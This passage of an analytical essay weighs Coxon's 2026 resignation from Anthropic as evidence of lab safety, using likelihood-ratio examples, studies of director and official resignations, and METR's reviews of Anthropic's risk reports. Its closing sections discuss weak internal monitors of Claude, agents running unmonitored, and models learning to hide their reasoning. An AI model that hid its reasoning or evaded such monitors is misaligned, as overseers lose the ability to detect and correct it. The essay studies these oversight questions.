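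The comparison is fair, but paddo goes too far in concluding that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The evaluators' first findings came out within two months, and Anthropic later delayed training its next models. Coxon's post may have contributed little to either step, since the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed both companies.

### Did he show that Anthropic is unsafe?

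Axios's headline called Coxon a whistleblower, a word that usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing. paddo argued that replies from Coxon's colleagues had turned the resignation into "a disclosure".

Coxon's interview contradicts the reading of his resignation as a disclosure of misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up, and he does not appear to have named a rushed launch, a skipped test or a broken rule at either company. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, announced before he arrived, is better evidence that competition has already changed its behaviour.

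Coxon could still call the company irresponsible without contradiction. A critic can object to a company building a product it believes might kill everyone, even if the company follows all its own safety rules. Anthropic would answer that worse companies would build the same thing if it didn't. That dispute is about Anthropic's strategy, and working there for four months does little to settle it.

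### A forecast about the race

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, read Coxon's thread more carefully than most. She pointed out that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He had also said that researchers who can see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Stanciuc saw these researchers as trapped rather than hypocritical.

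This reading fits the facts best. It also matches the two-company game, in which either company loses by waiting alone. Coxon had worked for both companies, but his forecast rests mostly on an argument about incentives that anyone could make.

The record since September is mixed. Coxon's argument suggests that both companies would press on, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its own training. However, Axios's sources in November still feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Coxon's forecast is also hard to judge because he set no date for it. If the alarm over his post helped persuade the companies to slow down, the forecast will look less accurate because people listened to it.

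### Was it old news?

Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news", and noted that Coxon did not claim to be revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Geudens (2026) recalled in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* that hundreds of prominent people in AI had signed a declaration in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher had already given a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specifically concerned losing control of advanced AI.

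They are right about the danger itself, but Coxon's newer claim was about candour. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but his account is consistent with Marks's remark about senior employees and with Amodei's comment that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, which gave CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) its headline. If Coxon is right, people who relied on the companies' interviews would have underestimated how worried their leaders were.

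### Was it marketing?

Huamani (2026) reported that some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. A company that says its product could end humanity is also advertising the product's power. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the public was hearing about extinction again just as the AI companies were about to sell shares.

Coxon anticipated the accusation and denied it in the thread. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because none of his equity there had vested. That answer doesn't cover his OpenAI shares. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested that a ban on improving its products might be necessary, which seems unlikely to have been an attempt to raise the share price.

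Coxon planned the publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo. The planning shows that Coxon wanted people to notice, as most people who resign in public presumably do, but not that he was insincere.

Benthall's suspicion is more reasonable when applied to the companies, which did have shares to sell. But having an alignment chief announce that his employer has no plan is a poor way to sell them.

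### Was the timetable exaggerated?

Coxon's best-known line was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) called the claim that extinction was coming soon "absolutely preposterous" and blamed Coxon's surroundings for it. He recommended a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies. Marcus had addressed it to the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper, who had interviewed Coxon.

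Critics and supporters tended to run together several claims.

| Claim | Did Coxon make it? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Yes | Colleagues confirmed the belief, but not clearly the date |
| Events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027 | Yes, to the *Wall Street Journal* | His judgement of the pace of progress |
| AI will kill everyone by 2030 | No | Nothing |

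The second claim comes from Crowdfund Insider's summary of the interview, *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Losing control of AI systems would be a disaster, but it would not necessarily kill everyone.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) objected to people repeating the warning as a date. He observed that a forecast of dangerous capabilities by 2030 is not yet a forecast of extinction, because someone would have to deploy those capabilities, which would then have to defeat the safeguards and kill everyone in the same period. Each step needs its own argument. He also warned against guessing a probability for each step and multiplying them, because the steps may depend on one another. For instance, an AI that could defeat one company's safeguards might well defeat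 everyone's.

Hubinger's endorsement doesn't establish the date either. He put the chance of extinction at more than 10% over ten years, or by 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over that time, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. Hubinger may well think the risk is not spread evenly, but he didn't say so in his reply. A 4% chance of everyone dying would still be appalling, but it is far from a prediction that everyone will die by then.

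Benthall asked for more precision about the danger. He defines risk as the hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. People who warn of extinction specify the exposure, which is everybody, but are much vaguer about the hazard, since "AI" could mean almost anything. He thinks more mundane harms are far likelier. This is a fair criticism of a thread on X, although the summer's break-ins had made one hazard more concrete.

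Hamiel's explanation is weaker, because working among frightened people may make someone more frightened without making them wrong. That influence is still a reason not to count Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Wang as four independent witnesses, since they work at the same company and have probably read many of the same arguments.

Coxon's view of the technology has held up better than the word "preposterous" suggests. He wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman and that progress was not slowing. Two months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. That supports his claim about the pace, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

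### A case for legislation

Politicians reacted within about two days. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

Coxon brought publicity to a bill to pause AI development that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was already drafting. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before the end of September. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Cruz's remark did not commit him to any bill.

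A law is a natural answer to the problem Coxon described, because it could bind every American developer at once and no company would have to stop alone. His resignation added little evidence for such a law, since employees of both companies had already asked the government for help in July. An American law would also not bind Chinese developers.

Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what to do about it. He did suggest a temporary ban, but he didn't explain who would enforce it, when it would end or how anyone would persuade China to join, all of which a legislator would need to know.

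### Why this post spread

More senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. The figures below come from Lichtenberg, paddo and Zeteo.

| Post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma on leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon's first post | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |
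| Coxon's third post, on extinction by 2030 | September 2026 | 24.1 million in two days |
| Hubinger's reply | September 2026 | 40.2 million in two days |

The counts cover different lengths of time, so the ratios are rough, but the timing could not explain a gap this large. The counts also measure views rather than people, and one person who sees a post five times can add five views, although MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Most viewers seem to have missed the rest of the thread, where Coxon explained himself.

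Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was that the public had turned against data centres. When Leike resigned, hardly any pollsters asked about them. Sharma posted in the month when opinion began to move from an even split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also linked the surge in concern about safety to this backlash and the approaching midterm elections.

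People angry about their electricity bills are more willing to share a post accusing AI companies of recklessness, though their bills are not evidence of whether AI will kill anyone.

The break-ins over the summer had also made loss of control easier to imagine. paddo gives most of the credit to Coxon's colleagues, since earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies. Hubinger's quick reply makes this plausible, though it may have reached 40 million views largely because Coxon's post was already spreading. The wording probably helped too. Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all", while Leike complained about "safety culture and processes" and Sharma wrote about a series of interconnected crises. The three cases differ in too many ways to work out how much each difference mattered.

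### Why reach says nothing about truth

Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. As people repeat a belief, it comes to seem more plausible because others keep hearing it, and the added attention leads to more repetition. This can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Leike.

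An information cascade is a related process in which people sensibly copy one another. Suppose people decide in turn whether to believe a warning. Each begins undecided and has a private hint that is right two times out of three. The first two have hints in favour and say they believe the warning. The third has a hint against it, but she can infer from what they said that they had hints in favour, so the odds are still two to one that the warning is true. She says she believes it, and so does everyone after her, whatever their own hints were.

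The millionth believer in this example adds no evidence to what the first two had. If the warning is false, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two hints are both wrong, and everyone will then believe it. Real crowds are less orderly, and many people who viewed Coxon's post didn't believe it. But the example shows how a huge number of people can agree based on very little evidence.

Coxon's first post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's, even though Leike had more authority and made a claim that reporters could check.

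The companies' own staff may instead have been voicing views they already held. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept quiet about a view begin to voice it once they see others doing so. An availability cascade, by contrast, can create new beliefs. Wang's remark that her peers commonly shared Coxon's view supports Mowshowitz's reading. Many employees had already spoken up, however, by signing the July statement six weeks earlier.

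## How much should a resignation change an outsider's mind?

Coxon's resignation could be evidence about Anthropic, whatever the size of its audience. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people would resign in public from a company whose safety work was in good order. If that happens every year, one more resignation is only weak evidence of a safety problem.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence, such as a resignation, should change an outsider's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If someone thinks a claim is 30% likely, the odds are 3 to 7, and evidence with a ratio of 2 raises them to 6 to 7, or about 46%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, however well it fits the claim, because it is equally likely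 if the claim is false.

### A worked example

In this example, where every number is invented, a company has 300 safety staff. In a normal year, 15% of them leave and 5% of the leavers publicly complain about safety, so an outsider should expect 300 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 2.25 public exits. If the company has weakened its safety work, 25% leave and 10% of the leavers publicly complain, so the expected number is 7.5. The outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the company has weakened its safety work, then counts the public exits over a year.

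The Poisson formula gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently of one another at a known average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. Six public exits have a probability of 1.9% if the company is normal and 13.7% if it has weakened its safety work. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 7.2. The odds rise from 0.43 (3 to 7) to about 3.1, which is a belief of 76%.

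| Public exits in the year | Likelihood ratio | Belief that safety has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 22% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 48% |
| 6 | 7.2 | 76% |
| 7 | 24 | 91% |

Each further exit multiplies the ratio by 3.3 (7.5 ÷ 2.25), so it takes at least five exits in a year for the evidence to favor weakening. A single public exit in a year is evidence against weakening, because a weakened company would nearly always have produced more.

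When a resignation makes the news, though, people usually know only that there has been at least one that year, not the total. The chance of at least one is 89% at the normal company and over 99.9% at the weakened one, so the ratio is 1.1 and the belief goes from 30% to 32%.

### How fragile the answer is

The most important assumption is that exits are independent. Colleagues talk to each other, share managers and react to the same events. Leike and Sutskever's joint exit from OpenAI is an example. If public exits at the invented company come in groups of three, six exits amount to only two separate decisions. The normal company would average 0.75 groups a year and the weakened one 2.5. The ratio falls from 7.2 to 1.9, and the belief rises only to 45%.

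The outsider also has to know what share of departing employees go public at a healthy company, and a modest error in that share makes the result badly wrong. If the true share is 10% instead of 5%, a normal year produces 4.5 public exits. Six public exits then have a likelihood ratio of 1.07 and raise the belief from 30% to 31%.

Exit agreements can make the number of people who go public useless as evidence. If the weakened company gets most of its leavers to keep quiet, so that only 3% go public, the expected number is 300 × 0.25 × 0.03, which is again 2.25. Any count is then equally likely at either company, so the likelihood ratio is always exactly 1.

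An outsider who only suspects such agreements should take much less comfort from a quiet year. If there is a one-in-five chance that a weakened company would silence departing staff in this way, a single exit lowers the belief to 8% instead of 0.7%. Six exits still raise it to 72%, nearly as high as they would without the suspicion.

### Real turnover figures

The best-known figures on turnover come from a 2025 hiring report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune described the figures as covering people hired over the previous two years. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, reports more precisely that 80% of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. If the same definition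 applies to all three companies, and people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these hires a year, DeepMind 12% and OpenAI 18%.

That makes the invented 15% look reasonable, but the figures support little else. They cover all employees, so they don't show how many safety researchers left. Anthropic's group was also very small. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the company had 85 employees at the start of the year, evidently 2023. If the group was about that size, about 17 people left, and two more departures would have erased Anthropic's lead over DeepMind. Eighty-five people would be less than 2% of the 5,300 Anthropic employed in September 2026.

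OpenAI's lower retention is harder to attribute to chance, but the period includes the revolt over Altman's dismissal and the end of the Superalignment team, so it may not be typical. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* also uses Anthropic's figure to promote the firm's views on recruitment, recommending disciplined interviews and "cultural alignment" to other young companies. That doesn't make the number wrong, but it is not an audited statistic.

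The same report found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. People might move in that direction because they think Anthropic is safer, or because they want shares in a smaller company that is growing quickly and has more jobs to fill.

Even the number of employees is easy to get wrong. In late August 2026, Fore (2026) put Anthropic's workforce at more than 2,500, but the company reported 5,300 for a date about five weeks later. An outsider who divided the number of departures by the August figure could have calculated a turnover rate twice the true one.

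The stock market listing makes the old figures even less useful. Employees who have been waiting to sell their shares may leave once they can, and some may have joined mainly for the shares. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons, and Mills reported that job interviews at Anthropic now include a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. If wealth alone raised annual departures at the invented company from 15% to 25%, the expected number of public exits would rise from 2.25 to 3.75 with no change in safety.

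Of the three best-known people to leave Anthropic publicly in 2026, only Sharma worked on a safety team. If the invented rates were correct, one such exit in a year would be reassuring. But the real rates are unknown, and a list of famous resignations omits the ones nobody noticed.

### What makes one exit informative

The resignations in the public record are plainly not equal as evidence. An outsider who has read what someone wrote on leaving will usually learn more by asking how likely that person would have been to write it if the complaint were false than by counting resignations.

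A departing employee might say that her company skipped a test required by its own safety framework. Perhaps there is a 20% chance that somebody would say this if it were true, and a 1% chance that somebody would say it through error or malice if it were false. The ratio is 20, which raises a 30% belief that the company skipped the test to 90%. Another employee might write a letter about the difficulty of living up to one's values at work. If the chance of such a letter is 30% at a company that cuts corners and 20% at one that doesn't, the ratio is 1.5, which raises a 30% belief that the company cuts corners to only 39%. These numbers are guesses too, but the specific claim would be stronger evidence under almost any plausible ones. Reporters can also check it, as they could with Leike's complaint about computing power.

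The person resigning also has to be in a position to know what happened. A researcher who heard about the skipped test secondhand might repeat the story whether or not it was accurate, so her account would add little to the rumour. A colleague whose job was to run the test would be much less likely to get it wrong.

#### What the leaver gives up

People give more weight to a resignation when the person leaving gives something up, and one explanation comes from economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the standard model of costly signals, which Spence restated in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981). In the simplest version, employers can't see who is productive and schooling teaches nothing useful. Employers still pay more to people with enough schooling, because productive people can get it more easily.

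Suppose the better salary is worth an extra $60,000, and a year of schooling costs a productive worker $10,000 and an unproductive one $20,000, in money and effort. If employers require four years, productive workers go to school because it costs them $40,000 to gain $60,000. Unproductive workers don't, because it would cost them $80,000. Any requirement between three and six years separates the two groups. If a year cost everybody $10,000, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. An expensive signal is therefore informative only if it costs some people more than others.

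Two researchers who each give up $1 million in shares lose the same money, but they may feel very differently about staying. Someone who is only bored can wait for the shares to vest, while someone who thinks she is helping to build a catastrophe wants to get out sooner. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his shares would have started to vest, which suggests that his concern was sincere. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is better evidence, since he could have signed it, left just as easily and kept his family's wealth safe.

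Both men showed that they were sincere. In Spence's model, employers can infer productivity from schooling because productive workers find schooling easier. Similarly, sincere belief makes the sacrifice of resigning easier to bear, even if the belief is false. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence that a resignation isn't a publicity stunt, but poor evidence that the person leaving has judged the technology correctly.

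How much people give up by resigning also depends on things other than their beliefs. Spence worried that some able people face high schooling costs, for example because their families are poor. Likewise, an engineer with a mortgage and a work visa may stay even though she is more frightened than a rich colleague who quits. A job offer from a rival can make up for much of the lost pay. One resignation thread has drawn over 100 million views, so people who resign in the future may expect attention, book deals or a political career. Insincere people can seek those rewards too, so a highly public resignation may become a weaker signal than it was in 2024.

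#### Confirmation by people who stay

An employee who publicly backs a departing critic takes a risk that the critic no longer faces, because she still works for the managers she has embarrassed. She also has no resignation to justify. It was therefore unusual that two current Anthropic employees confirmed some of Coxon's assertions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Employees are much more likely to give such support if a claim is true than if it is false, but their support is evidence only for the part of the claim it covers. In Coxon's case, it covered the danger and not any misconduct.

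Confirmation from several people also strengthens the evidence only if they learned what they know separately. If three witnesses' accounts each have a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27 when the witnesses saw different things, but it stays close to 3 when all three are repeating what they heard at one meeting.

### Company directors who leave early

Frontier developers are too few and too young for anyone to measure how often a resignation precedes real trouble. Researchers can do this for ordinary companies, which have thousands of departures and a public record of what happened next.

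Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied independent directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, at 2,282 American firms from 1999 to 2010. They found 7,154 departures by comparing each firm's list of directors with the next year's. Most were predictable, often because the director had reached retirement age, so the researchers built a statistical model of who would normally leave, using facts such as age, other jobs and attendance at meetings. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying another year, and about 30% of departures qualified. They then looked for trouble over the following twelve months.

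| Event within a year | Usual rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the accounts involving irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points |

Surprise departures had some predictive value, though departures as a whole had none. But a rise from 18.8% to about 22% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which would move the outsider in the worked example from a 30% belief to 34%.

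Directors might leave because they see trouble coming, or their absence might cause the trouble. To find out which, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 124 director deaths, since a death leaves a gap on the board but is unrelated to the firm's prospects. Firms did not perform worse or have more bad events after these deaths, which suggests that directors who chose to leave had seen trouble coming. With so few deaths, however, the test could have missed a modest effect.

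The study also gives a reason to pay attention to quiet exits. It cites research by Bar-Hava and colleagues, who found that directors generally do not give their true reasons for leaving. Directors have reputations to protect and often gain nothing from a quarrel. An unexpected departure was informative, and the stated explanation added little. The unexplained exit of a young head of safety at an AI company might therefore deserve as much notice as a passionate letter from a junior researcher.

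The result may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. A director sees the whole company's accounts and has a legal duty to supervise the company, whereas a researcher sees only one part of it. Directors leave to avoid being associated with a scandal, but an AI researcher may leave over a danger that is common knowledge in the industry. The bad events in the study were also frequent enough to count and happened within a year. The catastrophe that AI researchers fear has not happened, so nobody can check how often their resignations predict it.

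Outsiders get more information when an auditor, the outside firm that checks a company's accounts, leaves. A listed American company must report whether the two disagreed over the accounts and ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's report. The company must also report a finance chief's exit within four business days, though it need not give the reason. No comparable rule covers the head of an AI safety team. If one did, outsiders would at least hear about every exit at that level, and they might see both sides of a dispute.

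### Officials who resign in protest

Governments have a longer record of people resigning on principle. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, surveys resignations by senior American and British officials in the twentieth century. Shapiro (1976) reports the book's main figures in *Book Review*.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who went public | 8.7% | 53.8% |
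| Public resigners who regained an equal or better post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did | 20% | 41.7% |

British resigners were six times as likely as American ones to speak out. Weisband and Franck attribute the gap to the British system, in which a minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, and with it a platform and a career. An American who protested was likely to lose both. The worked example assumed that weakened safety doubles the share of leavers who go public. If what people stand to lose by speaking can change that share sixfold by itself, a rise in public resignations from AI companies may be due more to looser contracts and friendlier audiences than to anything the companies have done.

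Shapiro doubts that such statistics support any specific conclusion. An official who left quietly may have tired of Washington or had a strong moral objection, and a protester who never returned to government may not have wanted to. Thomas Jefferson would count as a quiet resigner because he did not openly attack President Washington when he left the cabinet in 1793, although he encouraged others to oppose the government's policy and later led the opposition. These are good objections to ranking protesters above quiet leavers, as Weisband and Franck do. They weaken the comparison between the countries less, since it is hard to see why motives would differ so much between British and American officials.

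More recent protests have been easier to interpret. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than 100 federal officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. For his second, *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by CREW, a watchdog group that often criticizes Trump, lists 72 officials who left publicly after superiors asked them to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath. Those 72 are a tiny share of more than two million federal civilian employees, but their resignations are informative because each concerns an instruction that a court, a journalist or Congress can investigate. Hardly any of the well-known people who left OpenAI and Anthropic have named an instruction they refused.

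### Exit, voice and loyalty

A resignation can make a company less safe even when it reveals nothing about how safe the company was. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty can keep people inside long enough for their complaints to have an effect. Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the best at complaining and the first to leave. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways lost their most demanding customers to lorries and then had even less reason to improve.

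Suppose four people at the invented company regularly challenge risky decisions, and each has a 30% chance of catching a given mistake. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 76%. If two resign, it falls to 51%. Yet two public exits in a year would lower the outsider's belief in weakened safety to 2%, even though those exits made mistakes more likely to go uncaught.

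How companies fare after a director dies is some evidence that organisations cope with such losses. But firms can choose a new director from a large pool, while few people can replace an experienced alignment researcher. A replacement would also need time to learn which decisions to question and whom to ask about them.

Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the complainers might leave. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in November 2023 by threatening to go to Microsoft, and hardly anyone had to leave. A safety researcher who resigns can no longer make that threat, though her resignation may make her former colleagues' threats more believable.

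*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested Hirschman's idea of voice on customers' tweets to US airlines. They found more tweets when service got worse, and their theory predicts more voice in markets with few competitors. Frontier research has few employers, so one might expect a lot of voice there too, and the employees' statement in July fits. However, complaining is much riskier for employees than for airline passengers, because employees can be fired.

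The people who leave also may not be the most worried. A terrified researcher may stay because she thinks she can do more good inside, and a colleague who never thinks about safety has no reason to leave over it. Many of those who leave may fall between the two.

### Disgruntled leavers and silent colleagues

Resentment makes a former employee more likely to accuse a company falsely, but her accusation can still be useful evidence. If she would accuse the company of skipping a test 40% of the time when it had and 20% of the time when it hadn't, her accusation has a likelihood ratio of 2. It should double an outsider's odds that the company skipped the test. She may also be resentful because her managers ignored a correct warning she gave.

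A habit of complaining is a better reason to doubt a resignation than a grudge is. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for his courage in leaving President Truman's cabinet on moral grounds. Shapiro counters with Truman's account that Ickes was notorious for "resigning" under Roosevelt whenever he didn't get his way. If Truman was right, Ickes would have resigned over small matters as readily as large ones, and the public could learn little from his resignation. Most of the AI researchers in the public record have resigned over safety from one or two companies at most.

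The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone who stays and says nothing approves. Robert Bork carried out President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor in 1973, after his two superiors had resigned rather than do it. Shapiro points out that Bork also opposed the firing and thought about resigning. Bork told Congress that he stayed because another resignation would have crippled the Justice Department. That testimony was self-serving, but he did then keep the prosecutor's office running and appoint a successor, which supports some of it.

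Clark discusses officials who stay in order to limit the harm, whom the legal philosopher David Luban calls "desk mitigators". Safety staff at an AI company can make the same argument for staying, as well as a financial one. Someone who keeps quiet while waiting for her shares to vest may agree with the company, disagree with it or have avoided the question.

Nearly everyone in the worked example also stays silent. Even if the company has weakened its safety work, about 292 of its 300 safety staff stay or leave without a public complaint, compared with about 298 if it hasn't. An outsider who has counted the public exits has already accounted for that silence, and would count it twice by treating it as separate evidence of confidence in the company.

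## What shows the inside of a company better than a resignation?

Besides resignations, outsiders can learn what happens inside Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies' own reports, from documents that courts force the companies to hand over, and from the evaluators or reporters they sometimes let in. How far to trust each source depends largely on who gets access, who controls the text, who pays, and what happens if the text turns out to be false.

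| Source | Who gets access | Who decides what the public reads | Who pays | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Its own staff | Anthropic | Anthropic | Lost reputation; possibly a fine under SB 53 |
| METR's reviews | Evaluators whom the company admits | METR, after the company's redactions | Mostly METR's donors | METR loses its reputation |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | The institute | British taxpayers | Embarrassment for the institute |
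| The S-1 | The company, its lawyers and its banks | The company, within disclosure law | The company | Investors can sue |
| Trial evidence | The two sides' lawyers | The judge | The two sides | Lying under oath is a crime |
| Access journalism | A reporter whom the company invites | The reporter and her editor | The publication | A correction, or a libel suit |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

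A company's own report can contain bad news. In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security side of the document, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had earlier failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against known chemical and biological weapons.

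In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. If a model did misbehave in some situations, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less sure about a model whose misalignment is pervasive and undetected, and rates its barriers as only "somewhat likely" to stop one. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is a sensible way to find errors but wouldn't help if Claude itself were misaligned.

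In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the report, including passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and based the review on that alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and did not change its conclusions.

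METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe as of July was low. But it agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. An argument from limited ability gets weaker with every new model, so METR's agreement about July is little evidence about the risk from models Anthropic has trained since.

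Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. That is a serious criticism, because a test that nearly always gives the same answer is hardly evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is higher than "low". If Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is higher, the rating should reduce the outsider's 30% only to 24%. (The numbers are invented.)

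Anthropic has systems that check Claude's work inside the company for signs of misbehaviour. Some examples in the withheld passages led METR's reviewers to think these systems were weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what the systems miss would help any person or model trying to evade them, but the omission made the public version look better than the full one.

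Readers of the public version had no way to correct for this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately positive, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Anthropic had disclosed plenty of bad news, including that agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Mowshowitz was right to add that condition, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic did not meet it on monitoring. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review.

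METR had been more comfortable with an earlier document, Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other internal materials in March for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR thought the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. So the gap between public and private versions is not always large, but outsiders need someone who has read both to tell them how large it is in a particular case.

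### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access has grown since that review. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

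Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and include a table describing much of what was missing.

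The lightweight review in October was therefore published in full, though Anthropic could have blocked it, while the deeper one was published without most of its best evidence. This is probably because evaluators can show others less as they get closer to a company's most valuable secrets. Readers of the deeper review also needed the evidence more than usual, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

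Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September for publishing more of the evidence about AI risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors do not yet have much to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the argument, and the public could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she says gives careful readers enough to interpret the evidence about as well as she can. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, though METR told its readers so.

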